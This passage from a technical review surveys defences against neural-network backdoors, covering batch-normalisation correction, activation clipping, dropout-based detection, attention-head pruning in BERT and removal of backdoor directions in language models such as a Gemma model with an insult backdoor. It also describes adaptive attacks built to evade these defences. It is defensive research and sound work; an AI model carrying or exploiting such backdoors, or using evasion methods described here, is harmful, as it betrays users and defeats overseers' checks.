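Pruning a neuron removes its contribution to the normal task along with the trigger's signal. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) instead keep all the neurons and shift their signals, a method they call Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA). They introduced it in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* and published a journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*, in 2025.

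BNA needs a reconstructed trigger. For every ordered pair of classes, a detector searches for the smallest change that moves clean images from the first class to the second. A backdoor makes this change unusually small. If no pair stands out, the defender leaves the network as it is. Otherwise, she adds the reconstructed trigger to her clean images and records how each neuron responds with and without it. She then applies a correction to each neuron's signal z:

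h(z) = max( min( (z − μ) / σ, ω ), υ ).

Here μ shifts the signal, σ rescales it, and ω and υ are its upper and lower limits. The defender chooses these values layer by layer to make the histogram of triggered signals match that of clean signals as closely as possible. If a neuron already has batch normalisation, the defender only adjusts its stored mean and standard deviation. In ResNet-18, this changes fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves about 11 million weights unchanged.

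The neuron from the worked example shows why BNA does more than re-estimate the statistics. With the stored values, an average clean signal of 0 comes out as −0.3. For an average triggered signal of 10 to come out as −0.3 too, the defender has to raise the mean from 1 to 11.

| Mean and variance used | Output for a clean signal of 0 | Output for a triggered signal of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored (1 and 10) | −0.3 | 2.8 |
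| Re-estimated from clean images (0 and 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Corrected for the trigger (11 and 10) | −3.5 | −0.3 |

The last row also shows that the correction moves a clean signal to −3.5, far from the values that the later layers learned to use. BNA therefore keeps the original network and uses the corrected one only as a check. If the original network predicts a class that the detector did not flag as a target, BNA returns that prediction. If it predicts a flagged class, the corrected network classifies the input too. When the two disagree, BNA treats the input as triggered and returns the corrected network's answer.

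Li and colleagues prove that moving the triggered signals closer to the clean ones steadily increases the share of triggered inputs that return to their original class. The proof covers a two-class network with one hidden layer, no ReLU and normally distributed inputs. It does not directly apply to deep networks, where matching each neuron separately may still leave unusual combinations of activations.

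The experiments are better evidence. Alongside the ASR, Li and colleagues report source inference accuracy, the share of triggered images the network assigns to their original class. With 100 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, BNA lowered the ASR of six triggers from 89–100% to 0.3–1.4%. Source inference accuracy was 84–89%, and BA fell by at most 1.3 points. In an attack where the trigger moved each class to the next, the ASR fell to about 1% or 2%, but BA dropped by up to 4.9 points. Every class is a target there, so the corrected network has to check every image.

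The next table shows the results for a patch trigger when the defender had only ten clean images per class. Neural Cleanse also reconstructs the trigger, but then fine-tunes all the weights on correctly labelled images that contain it. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it to guide the retraining of the original. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deletes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights.

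| Defence | BA (%) | ASR (%) | Source inference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 95.7 | 4.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.5 | 25.3 | 68.4 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 87.3 | 88.8 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 64.6 | 1.2 | 63.2 |
| BNA | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.1 |

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is the most informative, because both methods use a reconstructed trigger. Li and colleagues argue that 100 images are too few to retune millions of weights, and that BNA only has to match signals to those that clean images produce in the unmodified network. The gap was larger in a face recogniser for 18 people, again with ten images per class. BNA lowered the ASR from 97.7% to 0.5% and BA from 89.9% to 89.2%, while Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 96.9%.

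BNA was less successful with patterns that cover the whole image. With a blended picture, the ASR was still 12.8%. With a striped pattern (SIG), the ASR fell from 99.9% to 1.6%, but source inference accuracy was only 34%. The model therefore assigned about 65% of the triggered images to wrong classes other than the attacker's target, and the ASR does not count these errors. Li and colleagues report that the ASR was always below 1.3% on four further datasets, but their results include an ASR of 5.2% for a faint chessboard pattern on CIFAR-100. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, BA fell from 86.3% to 79.4%.

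The overall BA also doesn't show which classes the errors occur in. In the CIFAR-10 tests with a single target class, BNA wrongly treated 11% to 20% of clean images from that class as triggered. This lowers the overall BA by at most two points because the target is one class in ten, but it could matter a great deal if the target class were stop signs, for example.

BNA depends on the detector, which found all the backdoored class pairs in the CIFAR-10 experiments. BNA would not correct any pair the detector missed. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 90 with ten classes to 39,800 with 200. If the detector finds no backdoor, the network keeps its full BA. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which a defender applies without checking for a backdoor first, lowered a clean CIFAR-10 network's BA by almost 19 points.

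### A ceiling on activations

Activation clipping applies only an upper limit, without the shift or the rescaling. It replaces an activation a with min(a, c), and the defender can choose the ceiling c using only clean images.

In the toy network, a common ceiling of 1 lowers the activation of version A's trigger neuron from 10 to 1. The target class then loses by 4 to 1, and the attack fails. In version B, the ceiling lowers each of the five trigger neurons' activations from 2 to 1, so the target class still wins by 5 to 4. A lower ceiling does not help, because it also reduces the benign neurons' activations. At 0.5, the target class wins by 2.5 to 2.

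Separate ceilings solve this problem. The trigger neurons do not activate on clean inputs, so the defender can set their ceilings to 0 and leave the benign neurons' ceilings at 1. The target class then scores 0 against 4 in both versions.

Choosing the ceilings is harder when the trigger and the normal task use the same neurons. Suppose that real images of the target class raise each of version B's five trigger neurons to 1 and leave the four benign neurons at 0. With ceilings of 1, the highest value in clean data, the trigger still wins by 5 to 4. If the defender lowers the five ceilings to 0.7, the trigger loses by 4 to 3.5, and the network still classifies real images of the target class correctly, by 3.5 to 0. The defender may therefore have to clip some clean signals too, and needs a way to decide how low to set the ceilings.

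Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, automate this choice. UNIT first sets each neuron's ceiling at its mean activation on clean images plus four standard deviations. It then adjusts the ceilings by gradient descent, with all the weights fixed, to minimise

average of L(f_c(x), y) + α Σ_k |c_k|,

where f_c is the network with the ceilings in place and L is the usual loss on clean images. The second term pushes the ceilings down. After each step, UNIT measures accuracy on clean images that it has set aside. It halves α if accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed amount, two points by default, and doubles α otherwise. After about 50 steps, it uses the tightest ceilings that stayed within the allowance.

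Cheng and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that sets each neuron's ceiling at its mean activation plus the same number of standard deviations. This rule also gives neurons different ceilings, but it ignores how much the normal task depends on each neuron's high activations. They tested both on DFST, an attack that gives images a sunlit look. With 3.5 standard deviations, the simpler rule gave a BA of about 90% and an ASR of about 20%. With 1.5, the ASR fell to 4%, but BA fell to 40%. UNIT reached the same 4% ASR with a BA of 91.6%, so the optimisation matters, at least for this attack.

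### UNIT against fourteen attacks

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10% and clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR with UNIT (%) | BA with UNIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100 | 0.8 | 92.5 |
| Trojan (patch designed to excite chosen neurons) | 100 | 2.2 | 92.4 |
| Label-consistent | 98.5 | 1.1 | 92.2 |
| Dynamic (varying patterns from a generator) | 100 | 1.5 | 92.8 |
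| Input-aware | 98.0 | 1.0 | 89.9 |
| Reflection | 99.3 | 6.6 | 91.4 |
| SIG | 99.8 | 1.7 | 92.5 |
| Blended trigger | 100 | 1.2 | 92.0 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 2.4 | 91.0 |
| SSBA | 100 | 1.6 | 91.8 |
| LIRA (faint, learned pattern for each image) | 100 | 0.6 | 92.3 |
| Photo filter | 99.6 | 5.0 | 91.4 |
| DFST | 99.8 | 4.0 | 91.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 82.8 | 15.0 | 90.8 |

UNIT reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 3.2%. The best of seven other methods reduced it to 8.1%, although several beat UNIT on individual attacks. Adap-Blend was the most resistant attack. It is designed to make triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations, which leaves less excess activation to clip.

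Average BA fell from 94.3% to 91.8%, slightly more than the two-point allowance. UNIT checks that allowance on only about 500 images and picks the tightest ceilings that pass, which favours ceilings that happen to do well on those images. Clean networks lost between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so a defender loses roughly as much accuracy if there was no backdoor.

Cheng and colleagues present clipping as a way to handle neurons that serve both the trigger and the normal task. When they tested a pruning method on the reflection attack, BA and ASR fell together as the method deleted more neurons. This does not show that pruning must fail against the attack, because BNP reached almost the same ASR as UNIT against a reflection trigger on the same type of network and dataset, and lowered BA by only half a point. The networks came from different training runs, so the comparison is rough.

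Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT falls short against two newer label-consistent attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT. BA dropped by almost four points in each case. They suspect that these triggers barely change the distribution of activations.

A ceiling also cannot raise activations, so it could not counter a trigger that worked by silencing the four benign neurons of the toy network. BNA could in principle correct this, since it can shift signals up as well as down. Cheng and colleagues examined the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images. In all the attacks they plotted, these neurons had much higher activations on triggered images than on clean ones, so ceilings suit these attacks.

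### Attacks designed against the ceilings

An attacker who knows about the ceilings can try to keep the trigger's activations low. Cheng and colleagues report that UNIT withstood three adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker controls training and adds the penalty

α Σ_l ‖F_l(x) − F_l(T(x))‖²,

where F_l(x) is the vector of activations in layer l, T adds the trigger, and α now sets the strength of this penalty. As α rose from 0 to 100, the difference between clean and triggered activations shrank to about a seventieth of its original size, but the patch trigger still had an ASR of 100%. UNIT lowered the ASR to about 1% or less at every setting.

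NONE did much worse against a similar penalty. Cheng and colleagues attribute UNIT's success to the small excess activation that remains on triggered inputs, which the tightened ceilings can still remove. The penalty adds up differences over many neurons, so a few neurons can stay well above their clean range while the total is low. An attacker who kept every neuron within its clean range would leave UNIT much less to remove, as the example with shared neurons shows.

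In another adaptive attack, the trigger works only on images from one victim class. The attacker also trains the network on triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with ordinary features of the victim class, which could make triggered and clean activations harder to separate. The trigger worked on about 98% of images from the victim class and 3% of the others. UNIT lowered the ASR for the victim class to 4.4% or less, and BA fell by about two points.

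### Models without batch normalisation

BNP requires batch normalisation because it compares activations on clean data with statistics stored during training. Most transformers instead use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance from each token's vector whenever the model runs. Attention weights are also normalised afresh for each input. Neither process stores statistics from training that a defender could inspect. The entropy method does not need stored statistics, but it does need the poisoned data.

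In principle, BNA can work without batch normalisation, because a defender can insert its correction between any two layers of a finished network. Li and colleagues used networks that already had batch normalisation, so their experiments did not test this. A language model would also need a different detector, because the search for a small change to an image has no direct equivalent for words.

UNIT can be used on any network whose activations it can cap, including a transformer. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a patch trigger, then capped the activations in each attention layer. The ASR fell from 100% to 5.8%, and BA fell by 3.2 points, from 98.4% to 95.2%. Both results are worse than for the same kind of trigger in ResNet-18, where the ASR fell to 0.8% and BA fell by 2.3 points. This test shows that capping can work in a transformer,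 but it covers only one model and one trigger, so it doesn't show how reliably.

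## Dropout during training and at inference

Dropout disables units at random, so it can disrupt a trigger's pathway without the defender having to find the units that carry it. A defender can apply dropout at inference to try to interrupt the trigger's signal, or compare a model's predictions with and without dropout to find examples that contain a trigger. Training with dropout from the start might prevent the network from learning the backdoor, but it might also make the backdoor more robust.

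### Interrupting the signal at inference

Li, Zhang and Ma (2024), in *BeniFul*, tested inference dropout after noticing its effect by accident. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 with three attacks: a patch, WaNet and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a perturbation computed from a clean network. At inference, they randomly dropped a share of the fourth residual block's outputs.

| Outputs dropped | Accuracy on clean images (%) | ASR, patch (%) | ASR, AdvDoor (%) | ASR, WaNet (%) |
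|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 80% | 65.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| 90% | 55.3 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| 95% | 33.4 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

Dropout reduced clean accuracy more than the attack success rate (ASR), which is the opposite of what a defender wants. At a dropout rate of 80%, clean accuracy had fallen by 14 points, while no ASR had fallen by more than 0.2 points. At 95%, the network misclassified two thirds of clean images, but the triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

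A badly damaged network may give the same answer to most inputs, and if that answer happens to be the target class, the ASR will be high even when the trigger has no effect. The accuracy figures limit how much this could matter. If the trigger had no effect at a rate of 95%, about 33% of triggered images would still get their correct class, so the ASR could not be much above 67%. At 50%, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 22%. The measured ASRs are far higher, so the trigger's signal did survive. (This assumes that the single accuracy reported for each rate is roughly right for all three networks.)

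### The toy network at a dropout rate of 0.5

The toy network shows how a signal can survive the random loss of neurons. Suppose dropout removes each neuron independently with probability 0.5. Scaling up the surviving activations would multiply both classes' scores by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which is higher.

In version A, the attack depends on one trigger neuron. If dropout keeps that neuron, the target class scores 10 and the correct class scores at most 4, so the attack succeeds. If dropout removes it, the target class scores 0 and the attack fails. The attack therefore succeeds in 50% of passes.

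In version B, T is the number of surviving trigger neurons and B is the number of surviving benign neurons. The target class scores 2T and the correct class scores B, so the attack succeeds when 2T > B. The nine neurons can survive or be dropped in 2⁹ = 512 equally likely combinations. There are C(5, T) ways to keep T of the five trigger neurons, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

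| Surviving trigger neurons (T) | Ways to keep T | Combinations of benign neurons with B < 2T | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The attack succeeds in 431 of the 512 combinations, or about 84%. The classes tie in another 41, and the correct class wins in the remaining 40. Version B is more robust because dropout rarely removes enough of its five trigger neurons at once. Deliberately deleting version A's single trigger neuron would always stop the attack, whereas dropout leaves that neuron in place half the time.

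Repeating the test does not help the defender much. If dropout scales up the surviving units and she averages the scores over many passes, the averages approach the original 4 and 10, and the attack succeeds. If she uses a single pass for each query, an attacker can submit the same input again. In version A, five attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

However, the toy network does not reproduce the fall in accuracy. Without the trigger, the correct class wins unless dropout removes all four benign neurons, so it wins 94% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.5. This is unrealistically high because no other class in the toy network competes with the correct one on clean inputs. In CIFAR-100, the correct class has to outscore 99 others, some of which look similar, so a small loss of detail can change the result. When a trigger raises the target class's score far above the rest,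 dropout can remove much more of the signal without changing the result.

### Are triggered features sparse?

Li, Zhang and Ma suggest that their result shows, "to some extent", that the features of triggered inputs are sparse. They did not test this separately, and if "sparse" means that only a few units carry the signal, the result is evidence against this. At a dropout rate of 95%, the attack would succeed in 5% of passes in version A of the toy network and about 22% in version B.

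A rough calculation shows how many units the signal would need. Suppose that n units carry it and that any one of them is enough to produce the target class. The attack then fails only if dropout removes all n, so

ASR = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

An ASR of 94.3% requires n = 56. If no single unit could produce the target class alone, the required n would be higher.

But 56 units could be a small share of the layer, so the trigger's signal could be sparse and still have dozens of copies. Li, Zhang and Ma describe features with 256 channels, each a 4 by 4 map, which makes 4,096 values. Copies are especially likely if dropout acts on single values, because a channel that responds to the trigger may do so at several of its 16 positions. Even at a rate of 95%, such dropout would leave about 56% of channels with at least one value.

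These calculations assume that dropout removes each value independently. If it removed whole channels, all the copies within a channel would disappear together, and the attack would need more channels to survive. So the same dropout rate can disturb a backdoor by very different amounts, depending on whether it drops individual values or whole channels.

Li, Zhang and Ma's own defence fine-tunes the network on clean images with an additional loss that pushes the features at a chosen layer away from their original values. With 15% of the training set as clean data, it lowered the average ASR of five attacks on Tiny ImageNet from 99.1% to 2.4%, and accuracy from 68.5% to 65.7%. As with Feature Shift Tuning, forcing the features to change weakened the backdoor far more than deleting them at random.

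### Finding poisoned examples by their stability

If a trigger still works under dropout, a defender can use that to detect it. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds poisoned examples in a training set this way. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then looks for examples whose predictions barely change when she switches dropout on. She also needs some clean images for comparison, but not their labels.

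They first tried Monte Carlo dropout, a standard measure of uncertainty that runs the network several times with dropout on and calculates the standard deviation of the probability of the most likely class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, examples poisoned with a patch had clearly lower uncertainty than clean ones, but the uncertainty of examples poisoned with WaNet sometimes matched or exceeded that of clean ones.

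Changes in the predicted class separated clean images from poisoned ones better. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions on clean images moved to another class, while predictions on poisoned images hardly changed. Li, Chen and colleagues call this movement "prediction shift". Their networks had trained without dropout, so a trigger can become resistant to dropout even when it isn't used in training.

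To capture changes in confidence as well as class, they define a score, prediction shift uncertainty (PSU):

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σ_i P_c(x; dropout pass i).

Here c is the class that the network predicts without dropout, P_c is the probability it gives to that class, and k is the number of passes with dropout. If a clean image has a probability of 0.95 without dropout and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in three passes with it, the average with dropout is 0.15 and the score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A poisoned image with a probability of 0.99 without dropout and an average of 0.98 with it has a score of 0.01. The method flags examples with low scores.

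The defender must choose a dropout rate without knowing which examples are poisoned. With PSBD, the defender looks for a rate at which about 80% of predictions on the clean comparison images shift and the share that shift in the suspect training set is as far below that as possible. If 10% of the training set is poisoned, and 80% of the clean predictions shift but none of the poisoned ones do, then 72% of the training set's predictions shift, a gap of eight points. With 1% poisoned, the gap is 0.8 points, which chance variation could hide.

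PSBD then flags every training example whose score is below the 25th percentile of the clean comparison images' scores. The next table gives the share of poisoned examples it found, followed by the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adap-Blend, where it was 1% or 2%.

| Found / wrongly flagged (%) | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
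| Visible patch | 100 / 10.4 | 98.7 / 20.2 | 98.9 / 8.8 |
| Blended trigger | 100 / 13.5 | 91.0 / 20.7 | 91.9 / 10.8 |
| Trojan | 98.3 / 17.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 | 96.1 / 22.2 |
| Label-consistent | 99.2 / 13.0 | 94.4 / 20.3 | 83.9 / 3.9 |
| WaNet | 100 / 11.6 | 99.6 / 11.5 | 95.9 / 8.6 |
| SSBA | 100 / 11.3 | 99.9 / 21.1 | 88.6 / 20.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 98.2 / 18.4 | 89.9 / 19.4 | 94.9 / 9.5 |

PSBD's main strength is that it worked reasonably well against every attack. Several rival detectors failed against WaNet and Adap-Blend, partly because both attacks add extra images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, found only 5% of WaNet's poisoned examples on CIFAR-10.

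PSBD discards a lot of clean data. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 10% to 18% of clean examples. A rival method, SCAN, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% and found 89% to 100% of the poisoned examples in six of the seven attacks, but it found none in the seventh, Adap-Blend. Many of PSBD's errors are built into its threshold, since by definition a quarter of the clean comparison images fall below it. A defender would lose a similar amount of data even if the training set contained no backdoor.

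Finding most of the poisoned examples may also not be enough to prevent a backdoor. PSBD missed 4.1% of the WaNet-poisoned images in Tiny ImageNet, or about 410 out of 10,000. Li, Chen and colleagues did not measure the ASR of a network retrained on the remaining data, so their results do not show whether those 410 images would plant the backdoor again.

PSBD was slightly less reliable when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the share of blended examples it found fell from 100% to 90%. The average over all seven attacks was still between 94% and 97% on the three datasets.

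### Why clean predictions move

In most of the attacks on CIFAR-10, almost all the clean images whose prediction shifted under dropout changed to the target class. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias", in which training creates strong paths towards certain classes, and these paths determine the prediction when dropout removes the details that identify a clean image. As evidence, they show that a clean image and its triggered version produced very similar feature maps with dropout but different ones without it.

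It is plausible that a network damaged by dropout tends to predict the target class even without the trigger. If so, triggered images will keep that prediction even if dropout has destroyed the trigger's signal, so stable predictions don't show that the signal survives. A single comparison of feature maps cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

On Tiny ImageNet, clean predictions mostly moved towards a class other than the target, yet predictions on poisoned images still hardly moved. The general drift therefore cannot explain why the poisoned predictions were stable there, and some of the trigger's signal must have survived. This agrees with the accuracy figures in *BeniFul*, which limit how large the drift could be.

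Li, Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about PSBD and can influence training. The attacker adds the PSU score to the training loss to make clean predictions stable under dropout too. The ASR stayed between 90% and 100%, but PSBD still detected at least 96.7% of poisoned examples, partly because it selected a dropout rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

This evidence is limited because the added loss lowers the scores of poisoned and clean examples alike, and the attacker applied it only once every 50 training steps. A loss that made triggered predictions less stable, so that their scores matched those of clean images, would target the method more directly. However, PSBD is meant for a defender who trains the network herself, and an attacker who only supplies data could not add either loss.

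The tests also do not show how well the score would work on new inputs after deployment. A defender could calculate it for any input, but training on the poisoned examples may have made the network's predictions on them unusually stable. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little theoretical support and that they did not test it on vision transformers or larger datasets.

### Training with dropout

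Dropout during training could either weaken or strengthen a backdoor. If the backdoor depends on a few neurons being active together, dropout will often disable at least one of them, and the network may learn the trigger more slowly.

But training also rewards the network for giving poisoned examples the attacker's label even when dropout removes some neurons. In the toy network at a dropout rate of 0.5, the attack succeeds on 50% of passes in version A and 84% in version B. If ten trigger neurons with activation 1 shared the signal, it would succeed on 91%. The training loss therefore favours spreading the signal over more neurons, which would make the backdoor harder to remove by resetting a few of them.

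Controlled studies of other regularisation methods show that the choice of training method can matter a great deal. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of five kinds of flower, some of which had a black square added as the trigger. They compared ordinary training with four methods that constrain the final features or logits, training 50 networks with each.

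The soft nearest neighbours loss, which changes how the final features of different classes group together, was the most effective of the four methods. It lowered the average ASR from 82% to 51% with little loss of accuracy, but the ASR varied widely between runs. A loss that pulls images of the same class together and a penalty on large logits each lowered the average ASR by less. The fourth method, Manifold Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images' features, had little effect on accuracy. Truong and colleagues conclude that regularisation usually weakens a backdoor but can leave it unchanged or slightly strengthen it.

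Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, had a stronger effect in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). Ordinary training on poisoned data gave an ASR of 100%, while adversarial training kept it at 5% or less. With 5% of the data poisoned, adversarial training also raised the training error from 1% to 7%. Much of that increase could come from the network not learning the false labels of poisoned examples, which a defender would want.

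Neither comparison included dropout, so they cannot show which of its two possible effects is stronger or whether it can be treated as interchangeable with the methods they tested. Adversarial training directly penalises a network for changing its output after a small change to the input. Dropout changes only internal activations, and the labels on poisoned examples still train the network to respond to the trigger. A proper test would vary the dropout rate during training, measure ASR and BA, and then apply the same reset to each network to see how easily it removes the backdoor.

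Attackers can also use dropout. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, showed that dropout can activate a backdoor without any trigger in the input. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, showed that someone who controls which units a training service drops can damage the resulting model, even when the data are authentic. A defender may therefore add a risk by switching on dropout in an untrusted model or relying on someone else's implementation of it.

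### Transformers and deleted words

The inference results above come from convolutional image networks and may not carry over to language models, but a transformer's residual stream gives some reason to expect a similar outcome. Suppose a trigger's signal lies along a direction d in a token's vector x, so its strength is d · x. Dropout at rate p sets random entries of x to zero and divides the others by 1 − p. The average strength over many passes is still d · x, so dropout adds noise to the signal without weakening it on average. It also adds noise to the rest of the vector, and in a long answer this noise would affect every token. This prediction needs a test that drops activations in a backdoored language model.

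The word "dropout" can also refer to deleting parts of the input. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on a backdoored version of LLaDA-8B-Instruct. This type of model starts with masked positions and fills in many of them at once over several steps, rather than writing one token after another. They randomly deleted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens in each question, but did not drop any of the model's activations.

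When Cao and colleagues randomly deleted less than 10% of the tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) mostly stayed above 90%. Larger deletions reduced it further but also made the answers much worse. Without deletions, the backdoored model gave acceptable answers to about 82% of ordinary questions. With 10% or more of the tokens missing, that share fell below 60% for the backdoored model and below 70% even for a clean one. Cao and colleagues conclude that random deletion is not an effective defence.

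The result is little evidence of how the trigger's signal travels through the model. If a trigger is one token long, deleting 10% of tokens removes it from about 10% of prompts, so the attack success rate falls to about 90% even if the backdoor always responds when the trigger remains. Activation dropout leaves the whole trigger in the prompt and tests whether the model still responds to it when some activations are set to zero.

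Random deletion is also inefficient, because most of the tokens it removes are harmless. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence called UNMASK for the same type of model. UNMASK first looks for the trigger tokens, then trains the model to match the predictions a frozen copy makes on clean prompts.

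## Removing attention heads and activation directions in language models

Deleting parts of a language model at random mostly removes harmless parts, so a defender would rather find the ones that carry the trigger's signal. In Gaperon, a single attention head was too small a target, and a token's whole vector was too large. Several defences instead remove groups of heads, or a few directions in the model's activations or weights.

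### Pruning heads in BERT

For token i, an attention head computes a score s_ij for every token j, then turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).

The weights add up to 1, so one token with a very high score can take almost all of the attention. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a score of 0 and therefore a weight of 0.1. If poisoned training raises a trigger word's score to 5, its weight becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94, and the head's output then comes almost entirely from the trigger.

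BERT, a language model that developers often fine-tune for classification, usually bases its prediction on the final vector of a marker at the start of the text. If a head attends mainly from this marker to a trigger, the trigger can affect the prediction fairly directly. The same head may contribute little on clean text, so pruning the heads that matter least for the normal task might remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning applies the same reasoning to neurons.

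PURE, a defence from 2024, uses variance to choose which attention heads to prune and normalises attention to suppress poisoned features. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares PURE with six pruning strategies of its own, using BERT models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It covers two attacks. HiddenKiller rewrites sentences in a rare grammatical structure that begins with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites them in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

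All the strategies need clean labelled data, but neither the trigger nor a clean reference model. In the gradient-based strategy, the defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and gives each head h the score

I_h = Σ_batches ‖∂L / ∂W_h‖,

where L is the loss on clean text and W_h is the matrix of key weights, which help to set the attention scores. A low score means that small changes to these weights hardly affect normal performance. She removes the lowest-scoring heads in steps until accuracy on held-out clean text falls below 85%, then restores the most important heads from the last step. Finally, she returns to the original suspect model, removes the chosen heads and fine-tunes it.

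The other five strategies vary this procedure:

- The sparsification strategy adds penalties on large weights during fine-tuning.
- The layer-wise strategy removes the heads with the lowest variance, from 20% of them in early layers to 80% in the deepest.
- The ensemble strategy builds several models with randomly chosen heads missing.
- The reinforcement learning strategy usually removes the head with the lowest importance but sometimes picks one at random.
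- The Bayesian strategy measures each head's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and removes the least uncertain heads.

The table gives BA and the share of negative sentences that the model labels positive, which corresponds to ASR here.

| BA / ASR (%) | Grammatical trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9 / 41.7 | 92.3 / 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 91.5 / 33.4 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
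| PURE | 91.6 / 34.5 | 91.7 / 29.5 |
| Gradient-based | 91.6 / 31.7 | 91.3 / 30.3 |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | 92.7 / 33.6 | 91.0 / 31.6 |
| Layer-wise | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.5 / 33.0 |
| Random ensemble | 92.4 / 37.5 | 92.6 / 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 / 35.5 | 92.8 / 28.1 |
| Bayesian | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.6 / 29.5 |

Gradient-based pruning gave the lowest ASR for the grammatical trigger, and reinforcement learning gave the lowest for the style trigger. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, without pruning any heads, came within 1.7 points of the lowest ASR for the grammatical trigger and 0.1 points for the style trigger. The ASR of that baseline varied by almost four points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence that pruning removes more of the backdoor than fine-tuning alone. Results did vary less between runs with pruning, by only 0.9 points for the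 gradient-based strategy against the grammatical trigger.

The model still classified about three in ten negative sentences as positive, though the backdoor may not be responsible for all of these errors. Rewriting a review in biblical style can obscure its meaning, and Chapagain and colleagues do not report how often a clean BERT misclassifies the rewritten sentences. They also present a map showing that pruning shifted the model's vectors for clean sentences, and they treat this shift as a sign of successful removal. The map includes no triggered sentences, so it cannot show how pruning affected the backdoor.

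The kind of trigger may explain the modest results. Grammatical and stylistic triggers extend over a whole sentence, so no single word has to dominate a head's attention. The heads that recognise these triggers may also be useful for ordinary text, like those that recognise the German trigger in Gaperon. If so, pruning the heads that are least useful on clean data would leave them in place.

### Estimating a backdoor direction

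A defender can keep the attention heads but prevent them from writing in one direction of the residual stream. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) does this with a method called NEEDLE. The defender must already know the trigger and where to insert it, but doesn't need a clean reference model or poisoned training data.

She takes 100 prompts and runs each with and without the trigger. At every layer, she averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the model's responses. Write μ_t for the average with the trigger and μ_o for the average without it. The direction starts as the difference between them, from which she subtracts the part that lies along the ordinary average:

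d = μ_t − μ_o,

b = d − (μ_o · d / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o.

She then rescales b to length 1. If μ_o is (2, 0) and μ_t is (3, 1), the difference is (1, 1). Its first entry only makes the ordinary activation larger, so the subtraction removes that entry and leaves (0, 1).

The effect of removing a direction depends on which tokens are used to estimate it. Kim and colleagues removed directions from the weights of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% when they estimated the direction from only the last token of the prompt, but was 78.5% with the first token of the response and 5.5% with all the response tokens. Triggered and ordinary prompts differ on average along all three directions, but removing them had very different effects. Like the last-token direction, some features in Gaperon detected a trigger without controlling the output.

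When Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words, they found the attacker's output as well as pieces of the trigger. The closest words included "stupid" and "idiot" for a backdoor that insults the user, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for one that inserts a secret key into code. So the directions represent, at least in part, what the backdoored model is about to write.

### Protecting refusals

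The simplest way to remove the direction is to project it out of each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − b (bᵀW).

Since b has length 1, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along b. In Gemma, this lowered the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 5.5%. However, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

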